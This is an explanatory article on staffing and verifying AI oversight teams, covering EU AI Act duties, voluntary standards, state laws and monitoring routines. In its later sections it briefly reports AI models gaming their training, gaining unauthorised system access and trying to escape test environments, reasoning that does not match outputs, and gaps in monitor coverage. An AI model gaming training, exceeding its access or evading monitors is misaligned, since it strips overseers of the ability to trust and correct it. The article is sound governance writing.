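# AI oversight teams: staffing, responsibility and checks on whether oversight is carried out

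## What is an AI oversight team, and what does it oversee?

An AI oversight team is the group of people an organisation makes responsible for watching one or more AI systems and stepping in when they go wrong. Some members check the system directly, by reading individual messages or reviewing weekly figures, and others supervise the people doing the checks. Aviation and nuclear power have had similar arrangements for decades. They have spread to ordinary companies because AI systems now deal with customers, change records and spend money without anyone approving each step.

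Taobao, Alibaba's e-commerce site in China, began running such a system in May 2024, in a customer-service operation with 38,000 gig workers. According to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, a language model sorts the incoming chats and sends fewer than 10% of them to an AI agent, a program that chooses its own next steps towards a goal. The agent answers these customers directly. Workers monitor its chats, as does an algorithm that raises an alert when a chat looks likely to fail. A worker then takes over and finishes the chat. Workers can also take over on their own judgement.

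The workers and the algorithm watch the agent, but the workers' oversight also needs checking, as an experiment at Taobao shows. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 workers supervised the agent alongside their ordinary chats, while 345 others worked without it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), by the Tuck professor Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu and her co-authors, analyses the 680,676 chats. Service got faster and its quality did not materially change. Workers who took over kept quality up when the agent had reached the limit of its abilities, but generally did badly when the customer was already frustrated. On Lu's account, this was partly because they knew such chats were hard to turn round and put less effort into them. Taking over earlier helped somewhat. Testing the agent alone could not have revealed the drop in the workers' effort.

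The stakes are higher when an agent can move money. Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, advertises agents that can process refunds without human intervention if a company's permissions allow it. If a retailer buys one, a supervisor who notices the agent refunding orders long past the return date and stops it is overseeing the AI system. A manager might later pull fifty flagged refunds and count how many the supervisor opened before approving them. This is a practice check, which tests whether overseers and monitoring tools did what the procedure requires.

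A check on the system and a check on the oversight practice can give different results. The agent may make no mistakes in a month when nobody was watching, so the system looks fine but the practice check fails. Or the supervisor may follow the procedure exactly while the agent does damage, because the procedure has them checking the wrong thing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues for a test that would also catch the second case. It would measure whether people detect errors, how well and how fast they intervene, how heavy their mental load is and whether things recover afterwards, none of which can be inferred from the mere presence of an approval button.

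### Systems, providers and deployers

The retailer's agent is a general-purpose AI system, meaning that it runs on a model that can do many different tasks, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, distinguish the model from the system around it. Their example is ChatGPT, which combines a language model with a content filter.

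A provider develops such a system and puts it on the market. Gipiškis and colleagues distinguish the upstream provider, which develops the model, from the downstream provider, which sells a product containing it. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. If the retailer bought its agent from a software vendor that built it on an AI company's model, the AI company is the upstream provider, the vendor is the downstream provider, and the retailer is the deployer.

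An overseer is a person assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene when it goes wrong. All three companies may employ overseers, who will see different things. The AI company can study its model's behaviour across many customers but knows nothing about this retailer's returns policy. The retailer knows the policy but cannot look inside the model. Gipiškis and colleagues make the same point about testing, saying that deployers understand their own use better and can more easily predict how it will fail.

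### Why somebody has to hold the duty

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when people use an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Several people and departments often share the work. Oversight counts as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

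"Deliberate" excludes oversight that is assumed to happen just because a person is nearby. Gaube and colleagues hold that an organisation has to designate individuals, train them and give them a place in its structure. If it doesn't, the role can fall to people who may not have the time or knowledge for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that commercial chat products warn users to check the answers, and that agents ask users for approval as they work, which leaves much of the overseer's role to whoever is using the product.

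Formally naming an overseer does not ensure oversight either. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it, and then take the blame. For example, a supervisor might answer for bad refunds but have no authority to stop the agent. In their test case, a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that each would leave the job to the other.

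Their framework divides the setting into a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer consists of the work, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer includes the people who watch that work, their tools and their own rules. In their radiology example, the task is to find bleeding in the brain on a head CT scan. An AI tool highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability score, and a radiologist or emergency clinician makes the diagnosis. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits decisions, a clinical safety officer watches for drift (a gradual change in how well the tool performs), and software records the diagnoses and flags possible errors. This layer also includes the working time that the hospital sets aside for review.

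Gaube and colleagues then split the oversight layer into at least three:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist corrects an error in the AI-generated report on one patient.
- Systemic oversight looks across many cases and changes the system or the way people work with it. A designer sees the tool drifting and eventually retrains it.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining.

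One person can fill several of these roles. The radiologist who uses the tool belongs to the task layer, but moves into the real-time oversight layer when overriding a wrong output. The radiologist may also report a pattern of errors upwards, and a clinical lead can then suspend the tool for the affected conditions.

As Gaube and colleagues define the compliance layer, the compliance officer watches the same diagnostic task as everyone else and asks a legal question about it, so the layer is mostly not a check on the overseers. They come closer to such a check in a passing example of a compliance officer who monitors communication between frontline operators and developers. Whichever layers an organisation adopts, its design needs a separate check on whether oversight is carried out.

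The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar, and its developers have applied it on paper to four fields: hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises show that it can expose gaps in a plan, but nobody has yet shown that hospitals or companies organised this way suffer fewer harms.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

People can oversee an agent at three levels of involvement. They can approve each action, so that no refund goes out until a supervisor agrees. They can watch the agent work and step in, as Taobao's workers did. Or they can review results in batches, such as the week's refund totals and a sample of chats. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes these as approval checkpoints "in the loop", monitoring "on the loop" and batch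 review. It leaves the deployer to choose the combination based on how risky, complex and reversible each action is.

Which errors a person can catch depends on the level of detail they see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot see a wrong detail further down. For example, a reviewer could sensibly approve the plan "Refund the customer for the broken kettle" and not see the agent enter 400 instead of 40. Someone who sees every step, however, may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

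Approving each action gives the tightest control but is the hardest kind of oversight to scale. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents as producing streams of tiny, individually minor actions that can add up to severe harm without a clear moment for a human decision. Reviewing all of them would defeat the purpose of having an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that even workable oversight can be expensive for deployers. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports that users sometimes tune out repeated approval prompts. Anthropic's coding product now offers a mode in which the user edits and approves the whole plan first and can still interrupt later. This puts human judgement where users tend to want it, but it introduces the kettle problem.

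Aggregate review, by contrast, happens after the agent has acted. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that this is insufficient on its own when an agent takes actions that can't be undone, such as emailing outsiders or executing payments, and the remaining risk is unacceptable. To keep prior approval from blocking everything, it proposes software that traces which planned steps depend on the one awaiting a decision. The refund would wait for the supervisor while the agent kept correcting the customer's address.

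In practice people mix these methods. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, found that they set limits before the agent started, planned jointly with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a similar mix among software practitioners, whose level of oversight varied with risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure. Both studies concern people supervising agents that work for them, so the findings apply only loosely to a team that protects customers. Still, a team that lets each overseer decide how involved to be should expect time pressure to affect that decision, even though it is a bad reason to look less closely.

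Researchers disagree about whether limits set in advance count as oversight. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* counts them, on the ground that people still contribute, but earlier. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as requiring people who monitor and intervene, though they accept that systems of many interacting agents may need guardrails before deployment because real-time oversight may be infeasible. The disagreement matters less for staffing than it seems to, because someone still has to check whether the agent is getting around the limits. For example, if each refund is capped at 50, a person needs to notice when the agent has split one refund of 120 into three.

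### Why general-purpose systems are harder to oversee

The CT tool does one thing, and a senior radiologist knows what a mistake looks like. A general-purpose system isn't limited to one task. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of a language model that turns out to be good at giving convincing medical advice, although nobody built it for that or verified its accuracy. A customer could easily ask a pharmacy's refund agent whether two medicines are safe together, leaving an overseer trained on refunds to check a medical answer. The Gaube definition ties oversight to "a specific task", which fits the hospital well but fits the pharmacy poorly because its oversight team has to keep finding out what the tasks are.

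Convincing errors are hard to catch. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong. The radiologist has good cues because the score can be compared with the scan, but a language model's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones. Asking the model to explain itself does not reliably solve this. The Singapore report cites Anthropic research suggesting that a model's written reasoning does not always match the reasoning behind its output.

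Oversight also covers the tools an agent uses. Anthropic describes an agent as four components: the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can use, and the environment it runs in. A well-trained model can still do harm through a tool with overly broad permissions, so an overseer who reads only the chat misses part of the system. Speed makes oversight harder, especially when an agent hands work to other agents running in parallel.

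Finally, the model can change while the deployer's procedures stay the same. A provider that hosts its model can update every instance at once, and Anthropic says a single new generation can meaningfully change what agents are able to do. Supervisors who spent six months learning the old model's typical mistakes may be looking for errors that no longer occur.

### The team and its neighbours

Model developers are one of several other groups whose work resembles oversight. They build and retrain the system, and they build the mechanisms that let an agent pause and ask for a person. Gaube and colleagues nonetheless give developers a part in systemic oversight, so whether someone is an overseer depends more on their duties than on who they are. A developer assigned to watch for drift is an overseer while doing that work, but has an obvious interest in a favourable result.

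Security staff defend the system against attackers, including those who hide malicious instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. The oversight team needs to hear about such attacks, but it is also responsible for harm that involves no attacker, such as when an agent misreads the returns policy. An ethics committee typically considers whether to use a system and on what terms. It can take part in oversight by acting on evidence from the system's operation, as the radiology governance committee in the Gaube example does when it restricts the tool to certain patient groups. However, it meets too rarely to monitor the system itself. Outside regulators can require oversight and penalise its absence, but they do not run it. Internal audit, which reports to the board on whether controls work, is also separate from the team.

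An AI developer also needs an oversight team for its own use of its models. A system counts as deployed once people inside the company use it for work, even if no customer has access, and the developer is then both provider and deployer. Anthropic says that agents already increase productivity inside the company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and warns that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the resulting oversight. In such a company, the check on whether oversight is carried out has to cover software as well as staff. Somebody has to give the monitoring model an action that it should flag and see whether it raises an alert.

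## What do laws and standards require?

Most laws and standards on AI oversight require an organisation to assign someone to do the oversight, but few require it to check later whether that person does it. The binding rules are also narrower than people often think, and most do not cover the retailer's refund agent.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains the most detailed rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. The amendments postponed the main oversight duties and weakened the duty to train staff, but did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, the two central provisions on human oversight.

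### Article 14: what overseers must be able to do

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. It can also qualify if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the product laws in Annex I. Many medical devices fall into this group.

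Article 14 places its duty on the provider. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, the Commission's consolidated text as at 27 July 2026, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with less scrutiny than it needs;
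- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the measures can vary with the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. If the retailer buys an agent that ranks job applicants, for example, the provider could build in a control that puts a rejected applicant back on the shortlist, and its instructions could require a recruiter to read a sample of the rejected CVs.

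Article 14 is therefore about what overseers are able to do, not whether they do it. A vendor can supply a working stop button, for example, and the company's staff may never use it.

The article requires a minimum number of people in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on video, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. In all other cases, the organisation decides how many overseers to have.

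Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published a guide to the article, *Human oversight guideline*, before the July amendments. The Commission still has to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26.

### Article 26: what deployers must do

Article 26 of the AI Act sets duties for the deployer, the organisation using the system. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act from 30 July, shows that the amendments kept this wording.

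Each of these conditions can fail separately. A recruiter may understand the ranking agent well but lack the authority to overturn a ranking. Another may have the authority but have to review 400 rankings in a morning, which is hard to reconcile with "necessary support". The article leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so it sets no ratio of overseers to cases and no minimum time per review.

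Once the system is running, deployers must also monitor it on the basis of the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must report a serious incident immediately, starting with the provider. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. A retailer whose vendor hosts everything should settle access to the logs in its contract. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system at work.

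Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not expressly require a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants to test the people who oversee the system. The monitoring and logging duties concern the system itself. A log might show that a recruiter accepted a ranking at 10:04 but not whether she opened the CV. However, deployers must also take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use. If those instructions require recruiters to read every rejected CV, a retailer that never checked whether they did would struggle to show that it had met this duty. This is the closest Article 26 comes to requiring a check on whether oversight is carried out, and it depends on how specific the vendor's instructions are.

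### Article 4: AI literacy

Article 4 is much broader than the other two because it covers providers and deployers of any AI system, including the refund agent. It has applied since February 2025, but its wording changed in July 2026. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" of staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. The measures should take account of their knowledge and experience, the setting, and the people the system affects.

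The new text adds that organisations do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. The European Union justifies the change by citing the burden of compliance, particularly on smaller companies. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an account by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Commission originally proposed to remove the duty from companies entirely. Parliament insisted on keeping it in the form of "support".

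A company can therefore comply by providing suitable training, even if some staff learn little from it. Despite the change, overseers of high-risk systems will still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires. An organisation that uses one general AI course to meet both articles has probably misread Article 26.

### When the high-risk duties start, and which systems they reach

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The European Union attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

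If a system was lawfully on the market before its starting date, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One sale before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption may not last long for general-purpose systems, because providers often replace the underlying model and a regulator could well treat a new model as a significant change.

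The amendments also let the Commission limit the Act's design duties, including Article 14, where a product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must adopt the rules for this by August 2027. It cannot limit Article 26, so a hospital would still have to assign competent overseers to an AI-equipped scanner even if medical-device law replaced the manufacturer's duty. The exemption for machinery is broader. The Commission must add requirements reflecting Article 14 to the machinery regulation, but the list of provisions to carry over does not include Article 26.

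Whether a general-purpose system is classified as high-risk depends largely on what its provider says it is for. The Commission's draft guidelines on this, published in May 2026, are not binding, but Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* says authorities will probably use them as a benchmark. The provider's instructions, contracts and marketing count as evidence of the intended purpose. A vendor that advertises a general assistant for ranking job applicants may therefore have a high-risk system before anyone has used it that way.

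Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that the draft treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so adding it does not change their classification. An agent that ranks job applicants is still high-risk even if a recruiter reviews every ranking. The draft also assesses linked agents as a whole if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, so a vendor could not avoid the rules by having one agent score the CVs and another pick the shortlist.

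The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because ordinary refunds do not appear in Annex III. The risk for the retailer is that someone will use it for another purpose. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk legally becomes its provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a legal blog's guide to the draft, interprets this as covering a company that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, or builds an agent to sift CVs. On that reading, if a human-resources manager set the company's chatbot to rank applicants, the retailer could become responsible for Article 14's design requirements, even though it cannot inspect the system's model.

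The original provider would normally have to supply documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A retailer that ignores such a clause could take on a provider's duties without getting any of this information. The retailer's oversight team needs to know, well before December 2027, what staff are using the system for.

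### Who can check compliance in the EU

National authorities will supervise most deployers. The amended Article 75 gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive responsibility for supervising systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying model. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and regulated products. The AI Office also supervises the provider's own use of its system. If OpenAI used its own model to screen applicants for jobs in Europe, the AI Office would supervise it as both provider and deployer, while a retailer using the same product would answer to a national authority.

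The AI Office can enter premises, examine records, question staff and order a company to explain its AI system. It can also appoint outside auditors. An inspector could ask a recruiter how she handles low-ranked applicants and compare her answer with the logs. The regulation doesn't schedule inspections, so a company could oversee its AI system poorly for years without being inspected.

The AI Office's new powers allow it to fine breaches of any applicable provision of the Act, including those, such as Article 4, that are missing from the ordinary list of finable duties. The Office could therefore fine an AI developer over literacy measures, despite Article 4's softer wording.

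### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The rules on high-risk systems largely do not cover an AI company's internal use of its own models for research or coding, because Annex III does not list those uses. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more relevant. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm.

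Commitment 8 of the Code covers who manages that risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by the Commission's digital-policy department, sets out its three measures:

- Measure 8.1 requires a provider to define and allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must describe the allocation in its safety framework.
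- Measure 8.2 requires it to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.
- Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture, in which people take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk.

The inclusion of computing power is useful because a team that monitors an AI company's agents may need to run other models for this, and it will compete for processors with the researchers it monitors.

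Under the Code, assurance means giving the board, or a similar independent body, evidence on whether the company's risk processes are adequate. This goes further than Article 26 because it makes checking a separate responsibility, but it concerns the company's risk management as a whole. An assurance team could review the written framework carefully and never test whether the night shift opens its alerts. The section on responsibility covers the Code's guidance on which executives and committees should hold each role.

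DG CNECT devotes most of its analysis to Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and offers providers a detailed checklist. The analysis came out fifteen months after the Code, so until then signatories had little official help in deciding who should do what.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the underlying duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks are binding. Providers can rely on an approved code to show that they meet those duties, though the European Union says such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. Providers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

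### Voluntary frameworks and technical standards

Outside the EU, many companies start from the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is voluntary and open to any organisation. Four of its outcomes bear directly on oversight teams:

- Govern 2.1: the organisation documents roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for AI risk, and people know what theirs are.
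- Govern 2.2: staff and partners receive training in AI risk management that fits their duties.
- Govern 2.3: executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI.
- Govern 3.2: policies define and distinguish the roles of people who work with AI systems and people who oversee them.

These four outcomes are mostly about assigning work, but two others also involve checks. Map 3.5 has organisations define, assess and document their human-oversight processes, and Govern 1.5 calls for periodic review of risk management and its results. Neither specifies a method or a pass mark, so a yearly meeting and a monthly test with planted errors could both count.

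In January 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a profile that adapts the NIST framework to general-purpose AI, chiefly for developers of large models. It is also voluntary. Under Govern 2.1, it advises organisations to take on the risk-management tasks for which they have information or abilities that others in the supply chain lack. For the retailer, those tasks would include checking whether the agent follows the retailer's returns policy.

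ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, has stricter requirements for verification. It describes a management system for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. Managers must assign responsibilities and authority, keep evidence of competence, and arrange internal audits at planned intervals. The audits must check whether the organisation follows its own requirements as well as the standard's. If the retailer's procedure requires supervisors to open every flagged refund, an auditor has grounds to check whether they do. The standard is voluntary, although customers can make certification a condition of a contract.

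A certificate would not prove compliance with the AI Act. Data Protection Report points out that the Act's provider duties apply to the specific product, and that a general governance programme is only a helpful foundation. The retailer could have a well-run management system and still use a ranking agent that no recruiter can properly override.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the Act. Once a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. By May 2026, only three drafts had reached public consultation, according to Data Protection Report. They covered risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, but not human oversight. The secrecy of the process has also drawn criticism. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026),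 published in November, the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, pressed the Commission over how the standards bodies do this work.

ISO and its partner body IEC have a separate project on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. It is a guidance document, so auditors could not certify organizations against it as they can against ISO/IEC 42001.

### State frontier-AI laws and the White House accord

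California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. These laws focus on the largest developers and put no duties on a deployer such as the retailer, though other state AI laws may. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models above a set threshold of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe the internal governance that ensures the company carries out its commitments.

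SB 53 also covers a developer's internal use of its own models, which the AI Act's high-risk rules mostly do not cover. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from such use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The developer must send the state regular summaries of its assessments of these risks. It may not make materially false statements about whether it follows its framework, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation. This gives a company good reason to check its own practice before describing it publicly, but the law does not require an outside audit.

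New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar model of published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. The audits' findings will depend partly on how developers write their frameworks. An audit can catch a developer that ignores its own framework, but it will reveal little about daily oversight if the framework says only that "appropriate staff" monitor the company's agents.

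The federal government has relied on a voluntary White House accord, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its terms cover both oversight and verification, but nobody can enforce them in court.

### A financial regulator's approach

EU financial law already sets rules on internal controls for banks and other financial institutions. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an institution that complies with that law's governance rules also meets its duty to monitor a high-risk AI system.

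In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed AI guidelines for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and agents. Boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk, and institutions would maintain controls proportionate to that risk, including human oversight, testing and monitoring. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses the firm's risk. It may also ask a bank for evidence that it follows them, so a bank has a stronger reason to comply than a retailer has to follow NIST's guidance.

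### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Binding? | Whom it covers | Is it enough to assign oversight, or must someone verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | The design must make oversight possible |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, from the same dates | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign; verification is at most implied |
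| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Yes, since February 2025 | All providers and deployers | Support AI literacy; no test of results |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | No, but it supports binding duties | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Both, for risk management as a whole |
| NIST framework and Berkeley profile | No | Any organisation; the profile is mainly for model developers | Both, with no set method |
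| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, unless a contract requires it | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Both, through internal audit |
| California SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Mainly large frontier developers | Internal governance; no required outside audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Broadly as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Both, through annual independent audits |
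| White House accord | No | Six technology companies | Both, but unenforceable |
| MAS guidelines, as proposed | No, but they can affect supervision | Financial institutions in Singapore | Assign and monitor, in proportion to risk |

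## What should the team do from day to day?

Laws and standards leave most of the daily routine to the organisation. Gaube and colleagues describe it as a loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. They then go back to monitoring, partly to find out whether the intervention worked. In the template that comes with their framework, overseers also document the reasons for their decisions, which is in effect a fifth step.

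### One case from alert to record

Suppose the retailer accepts returns for 30 days, and a monitoring tool raises an alert because the agent has refunded €60 for a jacket bought five months earlier.

The overseer who opens the alert starts with the chat, which looks fine. The customer explained that the jacket didn't fit, and the agent apologised and gave a refund. But the log of tool calls (the commands the agent sent to other software) shows that the agent never opened the order record, so it never checked the date. The overseer searches for similar cases and finds 26 late refunds since Tuesday, when the vendor switched to a new model, compared with about one a week before that.

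She then assesses the risk, which depends on how bad the error is and how often it will probably recur. A single €60 refund hardly matters, but at this rate the agent would pay out more than €15,000 a month in refunds the retailer doesn't owe.

Under this retailer's written procedure, an overseer can correct any single refund but must escalate an error that occurs more than ten times. So she passes the case to her team leader, who reports the fault to the vendor and requires a person to approve every refund on an order older than 30 days. The customers keep their money because the agent had promised it to them.

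The overseer records what set off the alert, what she opened, what she found, and who decided what and why. On Friday she checks whether the late refunds have stopped. She also checks how long customers with faulty goods are waiting, because they may be owed a refund after 30 days and the new approval step could harm them.

Gaube and colleagues give two preconditions for a successful intervention. The overseer must be able to act, which takes authority, skill, willingness and an accurate picture of the situation. The action must also be feasible at the time. For example, the approval step will not work at night if nobody is on duty to approve refunds.

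### What overseers need to see

Monitoring has three preconditions of its own in the Gaube framework:

- The information is available. The overseer can see the tool calls, and can see them soon enough to act.
- The overseer notices it. The missing order check stands out on the screen instead of sitting on line 400 of a log.
- The overseer reads it correctly. She recognises the missing check as an error and not as a shortcut that the retailer allows.

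When oversight fails, a team should work out whether information was unavailable, unnoticed or misinterpreted, because the remedies differ. Better logs make information available. Clearer screens and ranked alerts help people notice it, while agreed standards and feedback on past cases help them interpret it. If people missed a warning, putting more data on the screen will probably make things worse.

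Information can be missing for mundane reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off the blocking of dangerous content on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. The setting also turned off logging, so flagged chats never reached reviewers, and more careful reviewing would not have helped. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026.

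A general-purpose system can go wrong in so many ways that the team needs several kinds of signal:

| Signal | What it could reveal at the retailer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The agent paid a refund without opening the order | The log has to cover every tool |
| Complaints and repeat contacts | The agent closed a case without solving the problem | They arrive late, and many customers never complain |
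| Drift | Late refunds rise after a model update | It shows up only across many cases |
| New uses | Customers start asking the agent about medicines | No rule exists yet, so no alert appears |
| Policy violations | The agent offers a discount that doesn't exist | The monitor needs the current policy |

Repeat contacts deserve more attention than they usually get, because an agent can look successful if the team doesn't count them. McKinsey's *The AI-powered bank* describes a hypothetical bot that handles 90% of disputes without passing them to a person. If those customers call back three days later because the bot didn't fix the cause, the total cost can rise.

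New uses are the hardest to catch with a rule. Gipiškis and colleagues suggest looking for them in publications, online forums and the traffic that reaches the model. On a small scale, a retailer could have someone read a few dozen ordinary chats a week and note any request that the procedure doesn't mention.

### From correcting one output to withdrawing the system

A team needs a range of responses. Shutting down the agent over one jacket would be excessive, but so would correcting late refunds one at a time for months. From the narrowest measure to the broadest, the retailer could:

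- correct or reverse a single output;
- block an action before it takes effect, or end the session;
- hand the conversation to a worker, as Taobao's system did;
- reduce what the agent can do, for example by lowering its refund limit or removing a tool;
- suspend the agent for one type of task or customer;
- ask the vendor to restore an earlier version or retrain the model;
- withdraw the system.

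Overseers can take narrow measures on weak evidence because such measures are easy to undo. An overseer who is only fairly sure that a refund is wrong should still hold it for ten minutes. Suspending the agent disrupts far more people, so it usually requires a pattern of errors, or one error serious enough that the team can't risk a second.

Some measures are available only to the developer. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that one of its models was learning to game its training process, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. If the retailer's vendor won't restore the old model, the retailer can only restrict the agent or stop using it.

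Withdrawal also requires preparation. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend releasing a system to a small group first, partly because it is easier to withdraw at that stage without much disruption. Later, the retailer needs enough trained staff to take over the agent's chats. If it has let them all go, it can't withdraw the agent without closing customer service.

### How automated monitors and people divide the work

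Nobody can read 100,000 sessions a day, so automated monitors read them and people deal with what the monitors flag. A live monitor checks an action before it takes effect, so it can prevent harm, but it has only moments to do so, and every false alarm interrupts a legitimate customer. An offline monitor reads the records afterwards, so it has time to analyze a whole session or compare thousands of them, but it runs too late to stop an action such as an improper refund.

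Anthropic uses both. In July 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company responded by building a classifier, an automated monitor that flags suspicious activity, for its own test environments. The classifier checks whether a model is aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

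With this arrangement nobody has to react within seconds, so the person who gets the alert can concentrate on finding out what happened and what needs fixing. It suits a test environment, where stopping a task by mistake does little harm. A retailer that ended every suspicious chat would annoy many honest customers, so it would do better to hold the refund and let the chat continue.

Anthropic has also extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. An earlier Anthropic risk report lists several other channels, including informal monitoring by staff as they use the models, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring and reports from outside users. These channels can catch different things. For example, an engineer may notice odd behaviour that no classifier is built to detect, but will see only a tiny part of what the agents do.

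Despite all this, Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier work on monitoring missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally it ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling reduces coverage, the share of activity that monitoring reaches, and this limits even a very good monitor. If a monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions it reads but reads only a tenth of all sessions, it catches about 9% of all harmful sessions.

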